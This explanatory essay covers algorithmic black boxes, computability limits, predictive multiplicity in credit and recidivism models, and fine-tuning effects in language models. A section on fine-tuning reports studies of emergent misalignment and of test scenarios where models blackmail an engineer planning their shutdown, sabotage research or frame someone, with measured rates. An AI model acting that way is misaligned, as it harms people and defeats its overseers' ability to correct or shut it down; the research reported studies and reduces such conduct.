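# Algorithmic opacity and unpredictability: why algorithms surprise people and what transparency can deliver

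## What people mean by an algorithmic black box

An algorithmic black box is a computer system that ranks, scores or sorts people by a method they cannot see or cannot follow. The phrase covers credit scores, search rankings, fraud checks on welfare claims and software that screens job applications. The usual proposed remedy is to open the box by publishing the rules or explaining the results. Lawyers, sociologists and computer scientists disagree about how much this achieves, partly because "black box" and "transparency" each have several meanings.

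An algorithm is a defined procedure that turns inputs into outputs. In *Thinking critically about and researching algorithms*, the geographer Rob Kitchin (2016) traces the word to twelfth-century Spain, where Latin translations of the mathematician al-Khwārizmī set out step-by-step methods of arithmetic. An algorithm does not require a computer. People may write the steps themselves or have a program work them out from data.

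A bank, for example, may want to know how likely a loan applicant is to stop repaying. An officer could write a scoring procedure by hand: start at 100 points, take off 30 for a missed payment in the past year, take off 20 if debts exceed 40 per cent of income, and refuse anyone below 60. Or the bank can give a program the records of several thousand past borrowers and let it find the numbers that best separate those who repaid from those who did not. The result is a model, the part of a system that holds a decision rule learned from data, and the learned numbers are its weights. The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, similarly defines weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output.

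Here is an invented model with three inputs. It first computes

z = −3 + 0.9 × (missed payments) + 2.5 × (debts as a share of yearly income) − 0.1 × (years at current address)

and then converts z into a probability of default, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). An applicant with one missed payment, debts worth 0.4 of income and three years at the same address gets z = −1.4, which is a default risk of about 20 per cent. If the bank lends only below 15 per cent, it refuses. Without the missed payment the risk comes out at about 9 per cent and the bank lends. This model has four weights. The large models that NTIA classes as "dual-use foundation models" have at least tens of billions.

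A manager chose the 15 per cent limit, which is not part of the model. A credit bureau supplied the record of missed payments, and a clerk typed in the income. A contract with a software supplier determines who may look at the weights, and a complaints desk decides whether anyone reconsiders a refusal. An algorithmic system is the algorithm together with the data, staff, rules, contracts and procedures through which it takes effect. Kitchin quotes the anthropologist Nick Seaver, who describes such systems as "massive, networked ones with hundreds of hands reaching into them".

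### The secret box and the forgotten box

In *The Black Box Society*, the law professor Frank Pasquale (2015) begins with two older meanings of "black box". It can be a recorder in an aircraft, train or car, or a system whose inputs and outputs anyone can observe but whose way of turning one into the other is hidden. Pasquale argues that people now live with both, because companies record them closely and tell them little about what happens to the records. A bad credit score may cost a borrower hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the borrower will never understand exactly how the scorers calculated it.

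Pasquale describes three ways of keeping black boxes closed. Real secrecy uses a barrier, such as a lock or a password. Legal secrecy binds people who already have the information, as when statute and an employment contract forbid a bank employee to discuss a customer's balance. Obfuscation hides information in a mass of other material, as when a firm answers a request for information with 30 million pages of documents. All three produce opacity, which Pasquale defines as "remediable incomprehensibility". His argument depends on opacity being remediable. Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, had called the workings of modern markets "unredeemably opaque". If Greenspan is right, regulators can do very little. Pasquale replies that firms may keep their activities opaque on purpose, to avoid or confound regulation, and that the law can make clearer what firms have obscured.

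However, Pasquale does not expect disclosure to do this alone. Financiers have responded to disclosure rules by making transactions more complicated, and Pasquale wants regulators to limit complexity that brings no substantial gain in efficiency. Even Pasquale, the best-known advocate of opening the box, sees transparency as an interim step towards intelligibility.

The French sociologist and philosopher Bruno Latour (1999), in *Pandora's Hope*, described a kind of black box that forms without anyone needing to hide anything. He defined blackboxing as the process by which technical work becomes invisible through its own success. Once a machine runs well, people attend to its inputs and outputs and forget its internal workings. Latour's example is an overhead projector in a lecture. While it works, the people in the room barely notice it. When it breaks down, repairers gather round it, and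 what seemed a single object becomes a lens, a bulb and many other parts, each a small black box of its own.

A loan score can be a black box of this kind even when the bank's analysts can inspect it. Suppose they can all open the folder that holds the weights, but defaults have stayed low for six years, the analyst who built the model has left, and nobody has looked in the folder since. A disclosure law would get the file released, but it wouldn't provide anyone who understood it. Latour also wrote, "Boeing 747s do not fly, airlines fly." Flying takes airports and ticket counters as well as a machine. By the same reasoning, the bank refuses a loan, and the score is one of the tools it uses.

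### Why people cannot follow a system

Locks, gag clauses and 30 million pages are all ways to conceal an algorithm, but people may also fail to understand an algorithm that nobody is concealing. In a 2016 article on machine learning, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity, each of which calls for a different remedy.

One form of opacity is deliberate secrecy, as when the bank knows its model's weights but doesn't disclose them. The obvious remedy is to make them public. Where that would reveal a trade secret to rivals or teach applicants to game the score, the bank can instead disclose them to an inspector who has agreed to keep them confidential.

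Burrell's next cause of opacity is lack of technical skill. Even if the bank publishes everything, most applicants cannot read code. Possible remedies are education or expert go-betweens, such as journalists and consumer groups. The writer Christopher Steiner offers an extreme version of the educational remedy, advising people to learn to build and maintain algorithms themselves. Kitchin objects that this treats knowing how to produce algorithms as if it were protection from their effects. The objection seems right, at least for borrowers, because being able to program does not change a borrower's score.

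The remaining cause is a mismatch between machine learning and human reasoning. A training program adjusts weights to reduce errors over thousands of cases, and those weights need not match reasons a person would give, such as "too much debt". A reader can still work out the reason from four weights, but when there are a million, few of which mean anything on their own, the engineer who trained the model may understand its decision no better than the applicant does. Burrell illustrated this difficulty with a spam filter. Publication and programming lessons will not help much here. Possible remedies are simpler models, approximate explanations after the fact, and tests that examine only the outputs.

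This last kind of opacity comes in degrees. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government software partly by how far anyone can inspect it. Hand-coded systems run on rules that people wrote. Glass-box systems learn their rules, but an expert can still read them. One example is a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using the same type of formula as the invented loan model. In black-box systems, even experts cannot read the learned rules. General-purpose systems, such as large language models, add another obstacle: an outside supplier usually trains them, and the agency that uses them cannot fully inspect the training data or the design. Agentic systems act over many steps, so an overseer has to watch a process rather than a single decision.

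The boundaries between these classes are not sharp, as Rystrøm and colleagues admit. A regression with thousands of variables can be too complex for a person to hold in mind, and so can thousands of intersecting hand-written rules. Ordinary software can therefore produce a mismatch similar to the one Burrell tied to machine learning. Research on Italy adds another cause, institutional opacity, which an organisation's procedures, habits and silences produce whatever technology it uses.

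### Opacity is not unpredictability

Opacity means that a particular person cannot find out or understand how a system reached an output, so the same loan score may be opaque to the applicant and clear to the bank's statistician. Unpredictability means that someone who knows the algorithm still cannot say in advance what it will do in use. Writers on black boxes often conflate the two, but each can occur without the other.

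| | Easy to predict | Hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule in the open** | A bank announces that it lends to nobody under 18, and it turns away every 17-year-old. | A published benefits rule refuses anyone out of work for more than six months, and it shuts out women on maternity leave. |
| **Rule hidden** | A bank keeps its score secret but refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy, as any loan broker soon learns. | A company's private model for screening résumés marks down women, to the surprise of the company. |

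Rystrøm and colleagues use the hypothetical maternity case to illustrate how a fully legible rule can discriminate when applied to real data. The rule is one line long and mentions neither sex nor children. Someone who knew how the agency's records treat maternity leave could have foreseen the result, but the rule's text contains no information about the claimants or the records. In the résumé case, which is real, Amazon trained a model on ten years of résumés, the model penalised applications that referred to women's colleges or sports, and the company scrapped it. According to Rystrøm and colleagues, the model had no single biased rule that an auditor could have picked out.

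Kitchin gives three reasons why the effects of algorithms are not always predictable. First, an algorithm works inside a network of relations that alters what it does. Kitchin's example is poor input data. Suppose the credit bureau has filed a stranger's missed payment under the applicant's name. The invented model then computes 20 per cent instead of 9, working exactly as its designers intended, and the bank loses a good customer. Second, algorithms have side effects and may act in unexpected ways when unsupervised. A score that rewards years at one address might discourage some borrowers from moving for work without the bank knowing. Third, algorithms contain bugs and biases. If a programmer lets the software read a blank address field as zero years, everyone who left the field blank looks riskier than they are.

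Kitchin also includes the users, who put software to their own purposes, resist it or try to outwit it, as website owners do with PageRank, the Google algorithm that helps order search results.

Some of these reasons weaken the case for opening the box more than others. A careful reader can find the blank-field bug in published code, but the code does not contain the stranger's missed payment or the borrower's decision not to move. Kitchin sets out the reasons in one paragraph and supports them by citing other writers, without working through a case. An investigator can use them to decide where to look, but needs evidence to establish how often each is to blame.

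In the working paper *Thinking critically about and researching algorithms*, Kitchin (2014) argues that access to a credit rating agency's system might reveal the formula the agency uses to sort people, but not necessarily the system's full logic or the choices that went into building it. Many programmers work on each such system, writing it in pieces over a long period and often using stock components from code libraries. Kitchin thinks it unlikely that any one programmer understands the whole system.

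### Transparency for whom

Transparency means making information about a system available to a named audience. There are several ways to do it, and they serve different people.

Disclosure makes rules, code or records public. Rystrøm and colleagues connect this openness with democratic participation, because citizens and their representatives need to inspect the basis on which officials exercise authority. For the bank, disclosure would mean posting the four weights and the 15 per cent limit on its website.

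An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output, meant for the person it affects. The bank might tell the applicant that, without the missed payment, the estimated risk would have been 9 per cent and the loan would have been approved. Rystrøm and colleagues treat explanation as a matter of procedural justice, because people can hardly contest a decision without knowing the grounds for it.

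An audit is a structured test of a system's behaviour or records against a stated question or standard, mostly for regulators, courts and the organisation itself. A regulator might use a year of the bank's decisions to compare how often it refused recent immigrants and long-settled residents with similar repayment histories. Auditors may examine the learned rule directly if they can read it, but otherwise they have to test the system's behaviour.

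These are poor substitutes for one another. The letter lets the applicant dispute the stranger's missed payment, but it doesn't reveal that the weight on years at one address disadvantages newcomers. The audit may well reveal this but do nothing for the applicant with the misfiled record. A bank could also provide the website, the letter and the audit without changing anything. Accountability also requires someone to answer for a system's effects and others with the power to make that person correct them.

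Critics of the open-the-box remedy argue from these distinctions that researchers should study the whole algorithmic system in its institutional setting, and that opening the algorithm is at most one part of the job. They reason that disclosure addresses deliberate secrecy but not the other causes of opacity. Even a reader who understands every rule may fail to foresee what the system will do, since that depends on the data, the users, other programs and the institution that acts on the output. The argument could fail in at least two ways. Most of the harm may come from simple rules that someone is hiding, in which case publishing them would prevent much of it. Studying the whole system may also be impractical. Kitchin, who favours this approach, concedes that it is almost impossible to know such a system fully, yet regulators and courts still have to reach findings.

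## Why reading a program's rules does not tell you what it will do

An expert who has the complete text of a program may still be unable to say what the program will do. This happens with rules that people wrote by hand, even very short ones, and in a different way with rules that a program learned from data.

### A two-line rule

A simple program starts with any whole number above zero. If the number is even, the program halves it. If it is odd, the program triples it and adds 1. The program repeats this with each result and stops if it reaches 1. From 26, the sequence runs 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, which is 10 steps. From 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. OEIS's *A006577*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists 18 steps each for 28, 29 and 30, and 106 for 31.

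A child can learn the Collatz rule, which halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. But nobody can see from looking at 27 that it will take eleven times as many steps as 26 to reach 1. The obvious way to find out is to run the rule. The Collatz conjecture, which Lothar Collatz introduced in 1937, says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1. Computers have confirmed this for every starting number up to about 2.36 × 10²¹, but mathematicians have not proved it for all of them.

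We can use algebra to predict some of the program's behavior without running it. Any number of the form 4a + 1 goes to 12a + 4, then to 6a + 2, then to 3a + 1, so three steps turn 13 into 10 and 41 into 31. This holds for infinitely many numbers, but what happens after those three steps depends on a.

The examples of 26 and 27 do not prove that running the rule is the only way to find the total step count, because someone may yet find a formula for it. But in 1972 the mathematician John Conway proved a limit for a wider family of similar rules with more branches, where the remainder after dividing a number by some fixed number determines what happens to it next. He showed that no procedure can take any such rule and any starting number and always work out whether the sequence reaches 1. These rules can imitate any computer program, so such a procedure would also solve an older problem about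 programs, the halting problem.

### Why no checker works for every program

A program halts if it eventually stops. It would be useful to have a checker that could read any program and report whether it halts. An argument that goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936 shows that there cannot be one:

1. Suppose someone has written such a checker, H. Given the text of any program P and any input x, H always finishes. It outputs "halts" if P would stop on x and "loops" if P would run forever.
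2. Use H as a component of a new program, D. The input to D is the text of some program P. D first uses H to find out what P would do with its own text as input. (There is nothing odd about this. A program that counts words can count the words in its own text.)
3. D then does the opposite. If H outputs "halts", D enters an endless loop. If H outputs "loops", D stops.
4. Now give D its own text. If H outputs "halts", D loops, and H was wrong. If H outputs "loops", D stops, and H was wrong again.
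5. H therefore gives a wrong answer about at least one program, which contradicts the first step. No such checker exists.

Running a program can show that it stops, but not that it never will. A program still running after a week may stop a minute later or run forever.

Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result from halting to any property of what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No checker can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property.

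No regulator can build a checker that correctly determines, for every lending program, whether it would ever approve a 17-year-old. Suppose a lending program first runs an unrelated program P on an input x, discards the result, and then approves whoever has applied. It approves everyone, including 17-year-olds, if P halts on x, and no one if P runs forever. A checker that was always right about lending programs like this one could therefore determine whether any program halts on any input, which is known to be impossible.

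Both results assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, and if it returns to an earlier state without new input, it will repeat itself forever. In principle one could watch for a repeated state, but 300 bits already allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, so this method is of little practical use.

### Programs that people can prove things about

The theorems rule out a single checker for all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular program, as with the algebra for numbers of the form 4a + 1. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, accepts that mathematical limits can make some software impossible to examine, but argues that designers can build systems that avoid those limits. This is one reason Kroll calls inscrutability a choice. In safety-critical fields such as aviation, engineers start from invariants, which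 are properties that must always hold. One invariant might be that when a pilot moves a control, the matching surface of the aircraft always responds. To maintain it, the engineers may require several actuators for each surface, so that if one fails, the others can still move the surface.

Similarly, if the first line of the bank's lending program refuses anyone under 18 and ends the run there, a reader can prove from that line alone that the program never approves an applicant whose recorded age is 17. The proof holds even if the rest of the program includes a model with a million weights. The bank can also guarantee that a loop finishes by having it run exactly twelve times, once for each month of records, provided each pass finishes. A loop that runs until some total stabilizes might never finish.

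This answers the theorems well, but it covers only the properties that somebody thought to state. A proof about 17-year-olds does not show how the program treats newcomers to a city. A proof also depends on hardware that few programmers understand and on borrowed code, which is larger than the program itself even in the simplest cases, according to an essay in the magazine Eurozine.

### The worry before machine learning

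According to the Eurozine essay, software was already hard to understand before machine learning, contrary to a common account. In 1987 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published a conversation between two computer scientists, Klaus Haefner and Joseph Weizenbaum. The moderator, Michael Haller, remarked that complex operations are often impenetrable even to the people who programmed them, who then treat them as a "black box". Haefner agreed, saying that more and more systems were too complicated for anyone to understand properly and that "a computer whose inner workings are unpredictable is dangerous".

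Haller probably got the idea from Weizenbaum, who told another magazine that year that no individual could fully understand any large system. Kitchin would later argue much the same. Weizenbaum's example was Globus, a simulation of the world economy with about ten thousand lines of code. The average iPhone app in 2013 was about five times as long. Weizenbaum had already pointed out in a 1976 book that most of the original programmers had left by the time such programs came into use. People were then afraid to change much, because a substantial change to a system that nobody understands is likely to break it.

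In 1967 the AI researcher Marvin Minsky attacked the belief that writing a program requires a precise idea of what it will do. Programming languages require precise spelling and punctuation, he argued, but programmers can rarely foresee how all the parts of a large program will interact. When several people write a program together, the saying that a computer only does what its programmer told it to do no longer applies, because "There isn't any one programmer." Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had raised the problem of speed in 1960. People may eventually understand any machine, but if that takes longer than the machine needs to act, their criticism comes too late.

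A chess program that works through every possible sequence of moves contains no learned rules, and its logic is easy to describe. But checking its work by hand would mean going through about 10¹²⁰ games.

Aircraft engineers have for decades relied on programs whose behavior they cannot fully predict. In fly-by-wire aircraft, where software passes the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, separate teams write different programs for the same task, and the programs run partly on different hardware. If two of three programs agree, they overrule the third. The engineers need to make it unlikely that all the programs fail in the same way at once, and they can do this without understanding every state of every program.

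### Two small models with their weights in view

Learned rules add a further difficulty because no programmer had them in mind. The team that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations, combined more than 800 models. Chris Volinsky, a member of the team, told the essay's author that there was no way to understand the result fully. But size is only part of the difficulty, as Burrell's 2016 article showed with two models small enough to inspect.

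One of Burrell's examples was a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes on a result. Here the inputs were the shades of the pixels in an image, the outputs stood for the digits 0 to 9, and a hidden layer lay between them. Burrell displayed the patterns that the hidden units responded to, and they did not match the parts a person might describe, such as the two closed loops of an 8. When Burrell retrained the network on the same images, the inner weights were different.

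Training starts from small random weights and adjusts them until the errors are low, and many different sets of weights can achieve this. Some sets differ only in the order of the hidden units. If two hidden units swap places along with all their connections, the network computes exactly what it did before, and a layer of 25 units allows about 1.5 × 10²⁵ such orderings. Others differ in more than order. A reader who has worked out what one hidden unit does therefore cannot assume that the unit in the same position will do it after the next training run.

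Burrell's other model was a spam filter with a vocabulary of 1,899 words. It works like the loan model, with words in place of missed payments:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₈₉₉x₁₈₉₉

Each x is 1 if the word appears in the email and 0 if it does not, each w is the learned weight of that word, and b is a constant. If the score is high enough, the filter classifies the email as spam. Burrell tried the filter on the Nigerian scam, in which a stranger promises a fortune to anyone who helps move it out of the country. A person recognises this scam by its story, but the filter uses only which words occur. The word "our" had a weight of 0.50, which counts strongly towards spam, while "Nigeria" had a weight of about zero, so it made almost no difference. Burrell then removed a mention of money and one polite word. The email was still obviously a scam, but its score fell below the threshold and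 the filter let it through.

Anybody with the list of weights could have predicted this by addition, so the spam filter is not unpredictable in the way that the Collatz rule is. If the weights were published, a patient reader, including a spammer, could work out exactly which words to delete. Without them, a reader's own idea of what makes an email suspicious is a poor guide to what the filter will catch. Addition helps much less with the digit network, because its hidden layer mixes all the pixels before the output units receive anything. Both models are small teaching examples, so they cannot establish how often commercial filters make mistakes like the spam filter's.

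### Training that spreads beyond its examples

A large language model is a neural network that produces text using billions of weights. Developers often adjust a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Several experiments have found that fine-tuning changed models in ways very different from anything in the examples.

The best-known study is by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025). *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how they took a model that its developers had trained to behave well and fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. When they then asked it questions unrelated to code, it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. A second model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, whether it is benign) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned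 only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. On eight questions that the researchers had selected, 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with 6 per cent on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

As a control, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the same flawed code but presented the code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The effect, called emergent misalignment, therefore seemed to depend on what the code implied about its author's intentions rather than on the code itself.

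Follow-up work supports the main effect more strongly than the control result. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, gave no misaligned answers before fine-tuning on risky financial advice and 40.7 per cent afterwards. Nadaf repeated the comparison of insecure and educational code on a model with 14 billion weights, collecting 400 answers from each version. The original model gave no misaligned answers. The versions trained on insecure code gave 1.8 to 5.2 per cent, and those trained on educational code gave 4.5 to 8.0 per cent, the opposite of the expected pattern. A finer measurement of the first training step did show a small difference in the expected direction. The role of implied intent therefore remains uncertain, at least for smaller models.

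There are two rival explanations of why training a model on a narrow task changes its behaviour on other topics. One is that the bad examples are evidence of what sort of character is producing the text, and training shifts the model towards that character on every topic. The other is that some of the weights that training alters for the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour. When Nadaf divided a fixed amount of bad data among four subjects, broad misalignment increased. That fits the first explanation better, since bad advice on four subjects is stronger evidence of a bad adviser than bad advice on one, but the result comes from a single model.

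The spread is partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it was broad but uneven across questions, and that a model's internal activity on reading a question before the fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer afterwards. Fine-tuning on harmless content can also have broad effects. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) cites another experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on outdated names for birds led a model to behave more generally as if it were in the nineteenth century. *Behavioral Couplings* also found that training on documents can link two behaviours in a way that tests miss until someone fine-tunes the model on one of them and the other emerges too.

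Even complete knowledge of the fine-tuning examples may not be enough to predict how a model will behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how a model should behave, then fine-tuned them. Models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the earlier documents.

Developers can also exploit this kind of spread. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop models made by their employer, Anthropic, from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In these tests a model acts as an office assistant or similar agent and can reach its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. The researchers measured Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehavior across tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. They then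 trained versions of the model on different material, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Further training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Very similar dilemmas, in which the assistant does not take the bait | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the assistant also reasons about its ethics | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
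| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Conversations in which a user has the dilemma and the assistant gives advice | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The roughly 10,000 examples in the second row achieved the least, although common sense would probably have put them near the top, since every one depicts the right action in nearly the same situation as the test. In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant takes no action. They look much less like the test, yet they matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The quality of these conversations mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate rose to 19 per cent.

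A low score on the test could also mislead. Training directly on similar dilemmas improved results on the test but not on a separate automated audit of other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the sabotage tests when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model was then drawing on stories about AI, many of them science fiction in which the AI behaves badly. They tested this by training a model on documents about the constitution together with new stories in which AI characters behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary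 safety exercises also helped, though the exercises never required them.

A company ran these tests on its own models, mostly small and mid-sized ones, and the scenarios cover only a few kinds of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues had access to the weights and the training material, much of which they chose themselves. They still do not fully understand why documents about the constitution work better than conversations with the same content, and they write that such gaps limit how well they can predict what their methods will do in new settings.

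## Why the same case can get different answers

When Burrell retrained the digit network on the same images, its weights came out different. This matters because equally accurate models often disagree about particular people. Even one model with fixed weights can give different answers to the same question, and a company may be running several versions of a system at once.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

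Suppose a bank tests two loan models on 100 past applicants, and each model predicts whether an applicant will repay or default. Each is wrong about 10 applicants, but they are never both wrong about the same one. They therefore disagree about 20 applicants. Both are 90 per cent accurate, so accuracy gives the bank no reason to prefer either.

Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models give the same person different answers. Researchers also use the term "Rashomon effect". The statistician Leo Breiman took the name in 2001 from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses to a crime give credible but incompatible accounts.

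Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two ways to measure it. They start with a reference model h₀, normally the most accurate one the developer can find, and a tolerance ε. If R(h) is the share of cases that a model h gets wrong, its competitors are all the models of the same type with

R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε

This group is the ε-level set. If the reference model errs on 10 per cent of cases and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that errs on at most 11 per cent. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one model in the set gives a different answer from the reference model. Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose answers would change if the developer replaced the reference model with one other model from the set.

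Ambiguity can be much higher than discrepancy. Suppose the bank has ten models, each wrong about a different tenth of the 100 applicants. Replacing the reference model with any of the others changes 20 answers, so discrepancy is 20 per cent. But every applicant would get a different answer from at least one of the other models, so ambiguity is 100 per cent. For risk scores, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) adapts both measures by counting a person only if their estimated risk changes by at least a chosen amount.

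Marx and colleagues proved that discrepancy cannot exceed twice the baseline model's error rate plus ε, the extra error allowed in a competing model. For the loan models, which have equal error rates, the limit is 20 per cent, which they already reach. Less accurate models can disagree more. Even the best simple models for predicting rearrest are wrong about a third of the time, so their limit is about two thirds.

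### How much disagreement researchers have found

Marx and colleagues searched for conflicting models in eight sets of US criminal justice records, with ε at one percentage point. Ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 per cent. One set came from an investigation of COMPAS, a risk tool that US courts use. In that set, a single competing model could change 17 per cent of the predictions, and 44 per cent of people had a prediction that at least one competing model contradicted. When the researchers used an easier method, training 1,100 models with ordinary software and comparing them, those figures fell to 7 and 10 per cent. The amount of disagreement a developer finds therefore depends heavily on how thorough the search is.

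Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that has informed decisions about parole and prison conditions in Catalonia since 2009. With researchers from the Catalan justice department, they wrote a program that applied the legal definition of reoffending to records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, identifying who had returned to prison for a new crime within five years. They then trained simple point-scoring models on the earlier releases and tested them on the 1,881 people who left prison in 2019. They found 78 models with nearly the same accuracy and similar error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality.

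The 78 models gave the same features very different weights, but two picked at random still gave the same answer for a randomly chosen person 91 per cent of the time. All 78 gave the same answer for nearly 70 per cent of people. For the rest, the answer depended on the choice of model, and most of these people had scores close to the threshold.

Singh and Castillo also calculated the lowest possible average agreement for a given number of models and error rate. For ten models that each err on 10 per cent of cases, it is 80 per cent, which is exactly the level of agreement among the ten loan models. The prison models agreed far more than their minimum because they mostly made the same mistakes.

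The 30 per cent in Catalonia and the 44 per cent in the COMPAS records are not quite comparable. For each person in the COMPAS records, Marx and colleagues looked for any model that would contradict the reference model. In Catalonia, Singh and Castillo counted conflicts only among the 78 models their search returned, all of which also had to lower the risk score when an inmate made progress in rehabilitation. Adding models to the 78 could raise the 30 per cent but never reduce it.

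In medical imaging, the amount of disagreement varies much more. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 neural networks on five kinds of image, including X-rays and blood cells. For each combination of image type and network design, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The 50 models of one design disagreed on 1.2 per cent of the blood cell test images, while those of another design disagreed on 50 per cent of the breast ultrasounds.

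The ultrasound models had only 546 training images and 156 test images, so models whose measured accuracy differed by as much as 16 percentage points still counted as statistically indistinguishable. A different test, which compares two models image by image, separated many more of them. For one design on abdominal scans, only 12 per cent of the other models were indistinguishable from the best one under this test. Some of the "equally valid" models were therefore probably worse than others. But a hospital could not easily have picked out the better ones in advance, because models that did well on the validation images, which developers use to choose between models, often did poorly on the test images.

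### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to use several models as an ensemble that answers only when they all agree and leaves other cases to a person. Lockfisch and colleagues tried this with groups of up to ten models. On abdominal scans, two single models of one design agreed on 95.9 per cent of images, while groups of ten agreed with each other on at least 97.5 per cent of the images that a group answered. On breast ultrasounds, groups of the same design agreed slightly less often than single models, 87.9 per cent against 90.0. The groups' answers were generally more accurate, but doctors would have to read the images left unanswered. On X-rays, whole groups sometimes agreed on a wrong diagnosis.

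Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) point out in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* that two small ensembles from the same training procedure can still give different answers on cases near the threshold. Larger ensembles reduce the problem but take more computation to run.

Another remedy is to adjust the models until their predictions agree. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) applies a method called pairwise reconciliation to 25 good models for each of four prediction tasks. The method finds two models that disagree strongly and collects the cases where one gives a clearly higher probability than the other. It uses the recorded outcomes to identify which model does worse on those cases, then shifts that model's predictions towards the outcomes and the average of all 25 models. It keeps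 the change only if the error falls, then repeats the process with other pairs.

The table compares this with picking a model at random for each person. Accuracy is relative to averaging the 25 predictions. Disagreement is the share of cases on which two models' probabilities differ by more than five percentage points.

| Prediction task | Disagreement after reconciliation | Accuracy after reconciliation | Accuracy with random choice |
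|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | −99.7% | +0.3% | −0.95% |
| Reoffending within two years (COMPAS) | −99.8% | −0.7% | −3.3% |
| Residential mobility | −90.5% | +1.0% | −1.2% |
| Travel time | −96.1% | +2.6% | −4.2% |

Reconciliation therefore removed most of the disagreement with little or no loss of accuracy, while random choice always lost some accuracy. A related step in the same work has a less obvious drawback. It treats people whose recorded outcome strongly contradicts the models' average prediction as outliers and flips those outcomes in the training data. A bank that did this could record a borrower who repaid against all expectations as a defaulter.

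Singh and Castillo preferred to settle disagreements in the prisoner's favour by giving each person the lowest risk score from any of the 78 models. Compared with single point-scoring models trained only for accuracy, this raised overall accuracy from 64.6 to 71.2 per cent, partly because most people do not reoffend. The share of non-reoffenders wrongly classed as likely to reoffend fell from 43.0 to 27.8 per cent, while the share of reoffenders missed rose from 17.0 to 31.1 per cent, though RisCanvi itself missed 84.3 per cent.

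None of these methods removes the need to choose between models. A bank can give consistent answers by using one model, but some applicants' answers will still depend on which model it picked. Marx and colleagues note that once a developer has found the most accurate model of a given type, the only way to avoid predictive multiplicity is to change the problem, by using other data, another type of model or further constraints. Better data may help a great deal.

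### Whether the choice is unfair

Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that arbitrary decisions become morally troubling when many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, because the same person may then be shut out of a wide range of opportunities for no good reason. They do not consider an arbitrary decision morally troubling in itself.

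If ten banks each use a different one of the ten loan models, a reliable borrower whom one bank refuses by mistake can get a loan from any of the other nine. If all ten banks use the same model, they all refuse. Reconciling the banks' models would therefore remove the protection that disagreement gives this borrower.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes how Creel bases the objection on contractualism, a moral theory in which an arrangement's acceptability depends on whether the people it affects could reasonably reject it. Applicants whom every employer's software screens out could reasonably reject the arrangement if there were a cheap and workable alternative that reduced this kind of exclusion rather than just moving it to other people.

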